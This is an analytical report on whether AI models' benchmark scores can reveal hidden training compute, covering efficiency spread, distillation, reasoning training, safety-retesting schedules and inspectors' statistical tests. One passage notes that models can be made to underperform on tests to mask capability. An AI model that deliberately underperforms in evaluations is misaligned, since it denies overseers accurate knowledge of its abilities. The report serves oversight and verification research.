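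Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's compute at nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B, which implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or a hundred times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. But GPT-4.5 leads Llama 3.1 405B by 8.7 points on the ECI, less than half of what the Llama slope predicts for a hundredfold difference in compute. The compute estimate is the more likely source of this discrepancy, but the scores alone can't establish that.

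Some compute estimates would also make the check circular. When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. It warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because estimates taken from the curve will necessarily agree with it.

### What overlapping intervals do and don't mean

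A test can separate two models even when their confidence intervals overlap. Two 90% intervals of equal width overlap until the gap between the scores exceeds 3.29 standard errors of one score. If the errors are independent, a gap of 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. If the models answered the same questions and the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, 1.96 is enough.

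The 7B and 65B models of the first LLaMA family fall between these limits. Their intervals overlap, since the 7B model's extends up to 103.4 and the 65B model's extends down to 101.7. But their scores differ by 13.8 points, and any difference above 13.0 is significant if the errors are independent.

Wang makes the same correction to Meta's report on Llama 3, which gave 95% intervals of about 7 points either side of each HumanEval score. With those intervals, a gap between two scores has to exceed 7 × √2, or about 10 points, to be significant. Many of the gaps in Meta's report are smaller than that.

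Overlap also depends on the test. Llama 3.1 70B and 405B aren't clearly different on the ECI, but a compute ratio of 5.8 should produce a difference of about 9 points on MMLU-Pro when scores are near 50%, even with the shallower slope that Mertens and colleagues found among large models. That difference is more than ten times the standard error, including seed variance.

### The compute steps at which companies retested

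AI companies have faced a related problem in deciding how much a model can grow before they need to repeat their safety tests. Three early policies reportedly set the threshold at two, four and six times the effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in methods as well as additional operations. A training recipe that gets twice as much capability from each operation doubles effective compute without any increase in training compute.

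OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The aim was to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change".

Anthropic reportedly scheduled tests at every fourfold increase in training compute. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), this schedule is meant to find warning signs before a model needs stricter safety measures. The policy commits the company to pause training before a model becomes too capable for the security protecting it.

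Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. To cover the gap between tests, the company planned to make its warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, before reaching a dangerous level.

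None of these reasons involves statistical power, which the table gives for each step. It is the chance of detecting the step from scores alone, calculated using the central slopes above and one model on each side of the step.

| Increase in effective compute | GPQA Diamond, one answer per question | GPQA Diamond, 16 answers per question | ECI, independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 17% | 53% | 25% |
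| Fourfold | 53% | 98% | 72% |
| Sixfold | 75% | over 99% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro would detect all three steps more than 99% of the time when scores are near 50%. Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller. On a test with 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is 7 points, and if scores rose with compute as steeply as they do on GPQA Diamond, a sixfold increase in compute would raise the score by only 9 points.

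A small step can be a good choice even if the evaluation is unlikely to detect it. The developer already knows from its records how much compute it has used. It runs the evaluation to learn whether the model has reached a dangerous level, and a smaller step limits how far the model can advance before anyone checks. Google DeepMind handles the noise differently, by placing the warning level well below the dangerous one. Its sixfold margin would correspond to about 9 points on a test like GPQA Diamond, or 2.6 standard errors with 198 questions and one answer each, so the margin would usually be larger than the error.

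The later policies rely less on compute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* called for testing the most powerful models "regularly", and for testing any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable.

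OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework added automated tests that it can run more often. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Capabilities Reports, which replace the earlier scorecard and assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing and external review.

Noise in the scores matters more under Google DeepMind's current rule than it did under the sixfold step, because the company now relies partly on general benchmark results to decide whether a new version has changed enough to need a full assessment. If it relied on a single run of GPQA Diamond, it would miss a sixfold increase in effective compute a quarter of the time. It also considers the model's size and origin, which would reveal a large increase in training compute but might not reveal an equally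 large gain from better methods.

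## Why equal scores can come from very different amounts of compute

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. The two models performed about equally well, but Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used only a fifth as much training compute. A tester who treated the scores as a guide to compute would have called the two runs equal.

OpenAI's recipe had the higher compute efficiency, which can enter the earlier straight-line formula as a multiplier, E, on training compute:

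score = a + s × log10(E × training compute)

A recipe with an E of 2 reaches a given score with half the compute that a recipe with an E of 1 needs. For two models from different developers, the formula gives

score difference = s × (log10(compute ratio) + log10(efficiency ratio)).

A model's score depends on the sum of the logarithms of its training compute and its efficiency, so we can't infer either one from the score alone. GPT-5 used about 1/5 of Grok 4's compute but was about 5 times as efficient, so the sum was about the same for both models.

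Developers' efficiency often differs severalfold, and sometimes tenfold or more. Test noise is small by comparison, since one standard error of a single score near 50% on MMLU-Pro corresponds to 5 or 6% more compute.

### The spread among 809 models

The best measurements of this spread come from Mertens and colleagues, whose regression on MMLU-Pro scores supplied one of the slopes used above. Written out, it is

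log-odds of a score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Dividing any of the effects by 0.79 converts it into compute:

equivalent compute multiplier = 10^(effect/0.79).

Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, so its models scored as if they had 61 times the compute of similar models from the small developers that form the baseline. DeepSeek's models scored as if they had 2.3 times the baseline compute, so Microsoft appears about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. The period effects show that the whole field improved, since a developer working between October 2022 and September 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the scores of models from July 2024 to March 2025.

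After these adjustments, models from the ten major developers still differ in compute efficiency, with those at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developer and release period don't account for this gap, so a single company can train two models in the same period with very different efficiency.

Some of the spread comes from errors in the compute figures. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 20 times the 3 × 10^24 cited at the start. They apparently counted all of the model's parameters, although it uses only a small share of them for each token. An overestimate that large makes DeepSeek's training methods look inefficient. For companies that publish little, the regression's estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to more than 500.

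### Why compute still dominates at the frontier

Across all 809 models, training compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, while model effects account for 47%. This seems consistent with a 41-fold gap in efficiency. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to training compute.

Top scores rose mainly because the best models used far more training compute. Llama 2 70B had the top score of the first period, 30%, and GPT-4.5 had the top score of the last, 85%, with nearly 5,000 times the estimated compute. In log-odds, the extra compute added 2.9 to the score, shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B was relative to other Meta models.

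A 5,000-fold difference in compute far outweighs a 40-fold difference in efficiency. But two rivals that release models in the same month may differ in compute by a factor of only three or ten, which a difference in efficiency can easily outweigh. Compute can therefore drive most of the progress over several years and still be hard to infer from two rivals' scores.

The 80 to 90% figure is also uncertain because it relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which is doubtful given the model's ECI score. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without outside estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model, and compute remained the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds. But they used the inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. With 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same slope puts compute's contribution at only about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

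### How large a surplus would stand out

Suppose an inspector fits a line relating score to training compute for many models from one period, and a suspect model scores above the line for its declared compute. The developer may have used more compute than it declared, or it may have used an unusually efficient training method.

If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. The logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so one standard deviation is 1.61/2.56 = 0.63, or a factor of 4.3. The inspector is looking only for a surplus, so a one-sided test is enough. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the surplus must be worth 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.49, standard deviations:

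minimum detectable ratio = 10^(2.49 × 0.63) ≈ 37.

This calculation favors the inspector in two ways. The 41-fold gap leaves out differences between developers, so it assumes that the inspector knows how efficient the developer usually is. An inspector who doesn't know this has to add the variation among the ten major developers' own multipliers, which has a standard deviation of about a factor of 2.9. The calculation also compares the suspect model with a trend line, and comparing it with a single rival model would add the rival's variation.

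| Comparison | One standard deviation (factor) | Minimum detectable ratio | Chance of detecting a threefold surplus | Chance of detecting a tenfold surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model against the trend, developer's usual efficiency known | 4.3 | 37 | 19% | 48% |
| One model against the trend, developer's usual efficiency unknown | 6.0 | 87 | 15% | 36% |
| Two models, both developers' usual efficiency known | 7.8 | 160 | 13% | 30% |
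| Two models, neither developer's usual efficiency known | 13 | 560 | 11% | 23% |

Raising alarms at random would catch a compute surplus of any size 5% of the time, so even the 19% detection rate in the first row is poor. The same benchmark can detect a compute ratio of about 1.3 between two models built the same way.

Errors in the compute figures make these ratios too high. Epoch AI gives its "confident" estimates a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. If the same range applies to each figure here, removing the error would lower the ratio in the first row from 37 to about 24.

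The spread may also be narrower at the frontier than among models of all sizes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how leading companies hire each other's researchers and copy each other's methods. If one standard deviation were only a factor of 2, a 5.6-fold compute surplus would be detectable. But the larger half of the major developers' models don't show such a narrow spread. In that group, the developer effects of Meta and xAI differ by 0.80 log-odds, which corresponds to about a 50-fold difference in compute at the group's shallow slope of 0.47. The factor of 50 is very uncertain because poor compute data affect this group most.

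The regression data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which now lead the field. The ratio also depends on the test. On MATH Level 5, the 90th percentile is 186 times the 10th, which would raise the ratio in the first row to about 160.

### How quickly recipes improve

The inspector's trend line also goes out of date as recipes improve. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of improvement from b, the recipe-quality term in their capability formula. They set k, the term for the effect of compute, to its average across Llama models, 0.168, and solved for b in each model that set a new capability record. b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

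Using each family's own k gives rates from 4× to 20× a year. Llama 3.1 gives the highest rate because it has the lowest k. If extra compute adds little capability, better recipes must account for more of the progress.

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 6 each year, training with three times as much compute has the same effect as about seven months of better methods. Several other estimates of the yearly factor are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three between about 3 and 4, including a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, of which a factor of about 3 came from better algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

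*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The top of that range comes from a 2025 analysis of catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fitted a line over time to the successive records for the least training compute used to reach that level. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell about 60-fold.

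One critic argued that the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because they set targets that later models could easily beat. The author reran the analysis without those models and got 16 and 44 times a year, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic also thought the method unreliable because its rates for single score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The author agreed that nobody should trust the exact figure, but pointed out that most of the rates were well above 3. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

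Two further objections concerned what the benchmarks measure. Developers may tune later models more closely to the tests, which the author accepted as a limitation. Later models also reason for longer before answering, so they partly replace training compute with inference compute. The author agreed that this might distort the comparison, but considered inference too cheap to matter much for dangerous uses. The author and the critic ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up, and the critic's forecast for one score level implied a 13-fold fall over the next year.

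The dispute over how fast methods improve affects how much of a score gap an inspector would attribute to compute. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, three times the compute is worth a year of better methods; at 60 times a year, it is worth about three months. The gap between open-weight and closed models has averaged 8 ECI points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the Llama slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to a compute ratio of 7.4. If the open developers' methods are four months behind, the remaining compute ratio is about 4 at a rate of 6 times a year, but only 1.9 at 60 times a year.

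None of these rates shows how much developers differ at a given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 6-fold estimate, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. An earlier paper of Ho's assumed that every company had equally good methods at any one time. Ho reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

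An efficiency multiplier can also change with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An inspector who measured a recipe's advantage on small models couldn't assume the same advantage for a large one. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's cap, so it is unclear how far the effect continues.

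### Reasoning training

Reasoning training can make scores a misleading guide to training compute. GPT-5 had less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to a title listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but it scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. At the Llama slope, that gap would mean that GPT-5 had about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5. It had less because OpenAI took a smaller model and put more work into post-training, the stage that includes reasoning training.

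The step from GPT-4o to o1 is a similar case. According to Epoch AI, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77% and the score on MATH Level 5 from 50 to 95%, probably with less than 10% more training compute. Applying Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute to the GPQA scores gives a compute ratio of about 260, while the curve that Epoch AI fitted to OpenAI's ordinary models gives about 9. Both figures are far above the true ratio, assuming OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which it hasn't confirmed.

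An evaluator can partly control for the effect of reasoning. Reasoning models usually produce many more tokens before they answer, so the evaluator can recognise them and compare them only with each other. Some let the user turn extended thinking off. In Epoch AI's comparison of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, thinking time and reasoning training contributed about equally to the gain, so turning thinking off would leave about half of the gain.

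Choosing tests where reasoning makes little difference also helps. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. One is GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

The evaluator still can't see how much reasoning training a model has had. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Two reasoning models with equal total compute could have had very different amounts of this training.

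### Longer thinking

A developer can also make up for less training compute by letting the model generate more tokens when it answers. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. The GPQA Diamond token counts given earlier imply a factor of 14.

In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models had used enough tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. So longer thinking can hide a tenfold difference in training compute on some tests, but it probably can't hide a thousandfold one.

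Inference compute is the easiest substitute for training compute to control for. Evaluators can run downloadable models themselves and give each one the same token budget. Testing at several budgets shows whether a model is still improving or has levelled off. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, evaluators have to trust the reported token count. The developer could generate many answers in parallel and return only the best one, although the extra work might show up as a slower response or a higher price.

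### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's compute figure normally excludes the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

Distillation can make the compute figures in a regression misleading. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute a major developer needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and distilling the original into it, so much of the apparent saving is compute already used to train the larger model.

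Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the training compute needed for broad abilities by a factor of several, probably less than ten. The reduction can be much larger for narrow abilities. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A tester who looked only at MATH would have thought the two models nearly equal, since the distilled model scored 93% and R1 scored 97%. On GPQA Diamond, however, the distilled model scored only 49%, compared with 72% for R1.

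In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that DeepSeek used such data to train R1 and V3. They also say that distillation greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed to develop their models.

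China had already rejected similar accusations in the spring. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House claim "pure slander", and TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. White House adviser Michael Kratsios, quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation.

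If the accusations of distillation are true, the technique may help explain how DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. An inspector who inferred from the scores that DeepSeek had used ten times its declared compute would have accused it falsely, because DeepSeek did use less compute and another developer had trained the teacher model.

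An evaluator can't reliably correct for distillation. Testing many kinds of ability helps, because small student models tend to fall further behind their teachers on questions that require broad knowledge. The teacher's developer can also search its records for suspicious use. It might find that a rival collected billions of tokens, but it couldn't tell from the records how much training compute the rival saved.

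### Tuning to the benchmark

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. This takes little compute and may do little for abilities the test doesn't measure. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics, which would help explain why efficiency varies much more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

The most direct way to control for tuning is to write new questions and keep them secret. A model that has memorised old questions or learned their format should then lose part of its advantage. Using many unrelated tests also helps, since it is harder to tune a model to all of them. A developer can still prepare a model for a whole subject without knowing the questions, but the model then gains real skill in that subject.

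Scores for such specialised models depend on the subject tested. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. If the Llama slope applied to both scales, we would estimate from the general scores that Astra had 1.6 times as much training compute as Fable, but from the software scores that Fable had 2.1 times as much as Astra. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't resolve this discrepancy, because it may come from real differences in what the two companies trained their models to do.

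## Whether a released model's performance can reveal hidden compute

An inspector who suspects a rival of hiding training compute might start with a released model that seems too good for the compute its developer declared. To get from the model's scores to a hidden surplus, the inspector has to assume four things:

1. The released model reflects the compute that its developer has.
2. The model's scores reflect its ability.
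3. The inspector knows how efficiently the developer turns compute into ability.
4. No other explanation fits the scores better.

If all four were true, a score well above the level expected from the declared compute would reveal undeclared compute, and a score at that level would rule out a large undeclared amount.

Accusing a developer of hiding compute takes fewer assumptions than clearing it. If a model is too good for the declared compute, a better model in reserve would only increase the apparent compute surplus. If the scores look ordinary, the inspector can't rule out a surplus without assuming that the developer has no better model and that the test scores reflect the model's full ability. Mistakes about efficiency can hide a surplus or make an honest developer look guilty.

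### What companies hold back

Most people couldn't use Google's best model for two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that cybersecurity defenders got it first, and Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gave Argon 53 points on its Intelligence Index in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper line. A tester without early access would have had to judge Google by models like Flash.

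Google announced Argon openly, and Artificial Analysis published its scores the same day. A developer that was hiding compute would avoid both.

Some models stay inside a company for much longer. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, and said it had used Behemoth as a teacher model for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion. Meta released Maverick but not Behemoth. Behemoth would take about 17 times as much compute to train as Maverick on the same amount of text, so an inspector who estimated the size of Meta's largest training run from Maverick's scores could have been wrong by more than a factor of ten.

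A released model gives at most a lower bound on its developer's compute. This bound is least useful against a party that has broken a treaty capping training compute. Such a party gains little by publishing a model trained above the cap, because publication would invite an accusation of cheating and the party can still use the model secretly for its own research.

The bound also applies only to the compute used in training. A developer may own many more chips than one run needs and use the rest to serve customers or run experiments.

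### Scores that understate ability

A developer can make a model underperform on tests, so an ordinary score doesn't prove that the model's capabilities are ordinary. Developers check for deliberate underperformance in their own safety testing. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

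Unintentional testing errors can also hide a compute surplus. A threefold surplus raises a model's GPQA Diamond score by about 6 points, but Anthropic and Epoch AI got scores 10 points apart for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An inspector whose set-up lowered a suspect model's score by that much would miss the surplus.

### How much one surprising score is worth

If the model is its developer's best and the test measures its ability accurately, the inspector still has to guess the developer's efficiency. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, one standard deviation of efficiency was a factor of about 4.3, even among models from the same major developer and period.

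Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a single score should change the inspector's mind:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood of the score with a surplus / likelihood without one)

Suppose the inspector initially assigns a 10% probability to the developer having used three times the compute it declared, and a 90% probability to the declaration being accurate. The odds of hidden compute are then 1 to 9, or 0.111. The model is then tested and scores exactly as high as expected for a model trained with three times the declared compute.

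If the surplus is real, the developer was exactly as efficient as usual, which puts the score at the peak of the bell curve. If the declaration is accurate, the developer must have been three times as efficient as usual. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477 and one standard deviation is 0.63, so this efficiency lies 0.477/0.63 = 0.76 standard deviations above the average. At z standard deviations from the peak, a bell curve has e^(−z²/2) times its full height, which comes to 0.75 here. The score is therefore 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as likely with the surplus as without it:

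odds after = 0.111 × 1.33 = 0.148

probability after = 0.148/1.148 ≈ 13%.

The score gives the inspector almost no evidence that the developer used hidden compute, because honest developers are often three times as efficient as expected.

A score that matches a tenfold surplus is better evidence. In that case z is 1/0.63 = 1.59, the curve is at 0.28 of its full height, and the score is 3.5 times as likely with the surplus as without it. If the inspector had given a surplus of that size a 10% probability, the odds would rise to 0.39 and the probability to 28%.

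The result depends heavily on how well the inspector knows the developer's efficiency. The table gives the probability of a surplus after the inspector sees the score, starting from 10% in every row. Its last row uses the earlier estimate for a developer whose usual efficiency is unknown.

| One standard deviation of efficiency (factor) | Score matches a threefold surplus | Score matches a tenfold surplus |
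| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28% | 97% |
| 4.3 | 13% | 28% |
| 6.0 | 12% | 20% |

When two models are built the same way, there is almost no uncertainty. A threefold difference in compute would lie more than ten standard errors from equality on MMLU-Pro, so their scores would be enough to detect it.

The result also depends on the starting probability, and 10% is only an illustration. An inspector who began at 50%, perhaps because of an informant's tip, would end at 57% after a score matching a threefold surplus and at 78% after one matching a tenfold surplus. An inspector who began at 10% would need a score matching about a 21-fold surplus before guilt became as likely as innocence.

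Suppose ten of 100 developers hide a tenfold surplus. At the detection rates worked out earlier, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five of those ten and four or five of the 90 honest developers. If the surplus were threefold, the test would flag only two of the ten, but still four or five honest developers.

### Watching for a change of pace

An inspector could follow a developer over many releases, but the results would not be independent evidence. A developer that has found good methods keeps using them, so all its models may score above expectations without hidden compute. If each model's efficiency were an independent draw, five models that each matched a threefold surplus would raise the probability of hidden compute from 10% to 32%, and ten would raise it to 66%.

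A sudden change in the rate of progress looks more promising, because a constant advantage in methods raises every score without making the scores climb faster. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect such a change using their capability scale. They simulated a history in which models' capabilities rose steadily and then began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy benchmark scores from this history and gave their method only the scores. The method estimated each model's capability, fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the leading models, and reported an acceleration if the slope increased enough at the bend.

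With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations barely shortened that time. Noise had the largest effect: raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The latter is closer to the case of one developer accelerating in secret.

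The method's main weakness is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated histories with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from 10% to only 23% at the average false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation and combining it with other evidence.

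A hidden compute surplus also may not make capabilities grow faster over time. In the real data, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the original capability scale. To double that rate through compute alone, a developer would need about 2.3 times the compute expected from its normal growth after three months, and 26 times after a year. A fixed threefold surplus produces a single jump of about 0.18 units, or four months of normal progress, after which capabilities rise at the old rate. The inspector would not see this jump if the developer already had the surplus when monitoring began.

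Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real models and found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69 in April 2024. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. In later data, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The clearest acceleration on record therefore coincided with a change in training methods.

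### How far above the trend a release would have to be

Epoch AI draws a 90% band around its trend in record-setting models, meaning the next record-setting model should fall inside the band 90% of the time. To build the band, it refits the trend to each of the 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. About one record-setting model in 20 should land above the upper edge by chance.

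The distance from the trend to the upper edge converts to compute at the Llama slope of 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The last column of the table uses the steepest and shallowest family slopes, 11 and 6.6.

| Date | Trend (ECI) | Upper edge (ECI) | Distance (points) | Surplus that reaches the edge | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | 150.1 | 153.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 times | 2.1 to 3.3 |
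| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 166.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 times | 2.8 to 5.6 |
| 3 December 2026 | 168.8 | 175.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 times | 3.7 to 8.7 |

The band widens because the 500 refitted trends have different slopes and so diverge over time. The December row is also an extrapolation, since Epoch AI fitted the trend to models released up to June 2026. In 2026, a compute surplus of roughly 3 to 5 times would lift a model from the trend to the edge of the band, but the model would cross the edge only about half the time because chance could push it down as well as up. For the model to cross four times in five, the surplus would have to be about 6.5-fold in June and about tenfold in December.

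These figures apply only to a developer that would otherwise have been on the frontier trend. A developer well behind the leaders could hide a very large surplus of compute and still appear to be catching up. For example, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2, when the trend stood at 164.5 and the upper edge of the band at 169.9. DeepSeek would have needed about 40 times the compute it used to score above the band.

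OpenAI's o1 would have been wrongly flagged for hidden compute. In December 2024, it scored 142.7, while the trend for models without reasoning was at 134.3 and the upper edge of the band around it was at about 139.2. At the Llama slope, the 8.4 points between o1 and the trend correspond to about eight times as much compute. But the gain came mainly from reasoning, for which OpenAI had probably used less than 10% more training compute. Epoch AI drew this older band with data up to February 2025, so an inspector in December 2024 would have had a slightly different band, but o1 was 3.5 points above the edge.

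Epoch AI now fits a separate trend to reasoning models, starting with those released in September 2024, and none of the 13 record-setting models used to fit it lies more than about 1.7 points above it. An inspector would have made the same update to the baseline and stopped suspecting OpenAI. But the update came after the new method was public. If a developer keeps a new method secret, outsiders will compare its next model with the old baseline and may wrongly infer that the developer used extra chips.

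### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's releases of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 started a public argument about whether the company had more compute than it admitted. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, worth about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the same generation as the H800. In an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cited a report of the same number but warned that it might not be true.

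Both figures could be right, because one describes a training run and the other a stock of chips. If all 50,000 chips were as fast as H800s, they could have completed the V3 run in under three days. The company might have used the chips to run experiments, serve customers or train other models, and V3's scores would be the same in each case.

Amodei argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. He rated V3 below the best American models and argued that its low training cost roughly fit that trend, so he didn't treat it as suspicious.

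V3 and R1 also fit the public trend. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI, about 1.3 points below the trend for non-reasoning models at the time of its release. R1 scored 139.7, about 2.6 points below the trend for reasoning models. An inspector looking only for models above the band would have flagged neither.

The comparison looks very different if the inspector uses declared compute. V3 scored 4.1 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek's declared figures imply that it used about a thirteenth of the training compute. If the two models had been trained with the same recipe, the Llama slope would put V3's compute at about 2.8 times Llama's, or 36 times what DeepSeek declared. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, five months of better methods would explain a factor of about 2, leaving a factor of 17 unexplained.

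When an inspector compares two developers' models and knows how efficient each developer usually is, a factor of 17 is 1.4 standard deviations, below the 1.64 required for a 5% false-alarm rate. Llama 3.1 405B is also a poor baseline because it used a lot of compute for its score, and distillation could explain part of the remaining gap if the American agencies' allegations are correct. The scores are compatible with an honest declaration, and they do not indicate how many chips DeepSeek owned.

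### Google's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon

Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. The company attributed this score to more compute and organisational investment. In its safety report, Google also considered whether AI had sped up its research and found no significant overall acceleration, although AI had automated some parts of the work.

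Nobody outside Google could have made that diagnosis from the scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and led GPT-6.1 Sol by one point, so Google appeared to have caught up with its rivals. Argon looked exceptional only when compared with Google's own models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the last Google model above the Flash class, had scored 30.

The 23-point jump has several possible causes. Google had more than seven months to improve its methods between the two models. Argon also generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, while Astra generated 27,000 for the same score. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates of how inference compute substitutes for training compute imply that generating 2.3 times as many tokens could make up for training with about half the compute. If those estimates hold for Argon and Astra, their equal scores are consistent with Google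 having used less training compute than OpenAI.

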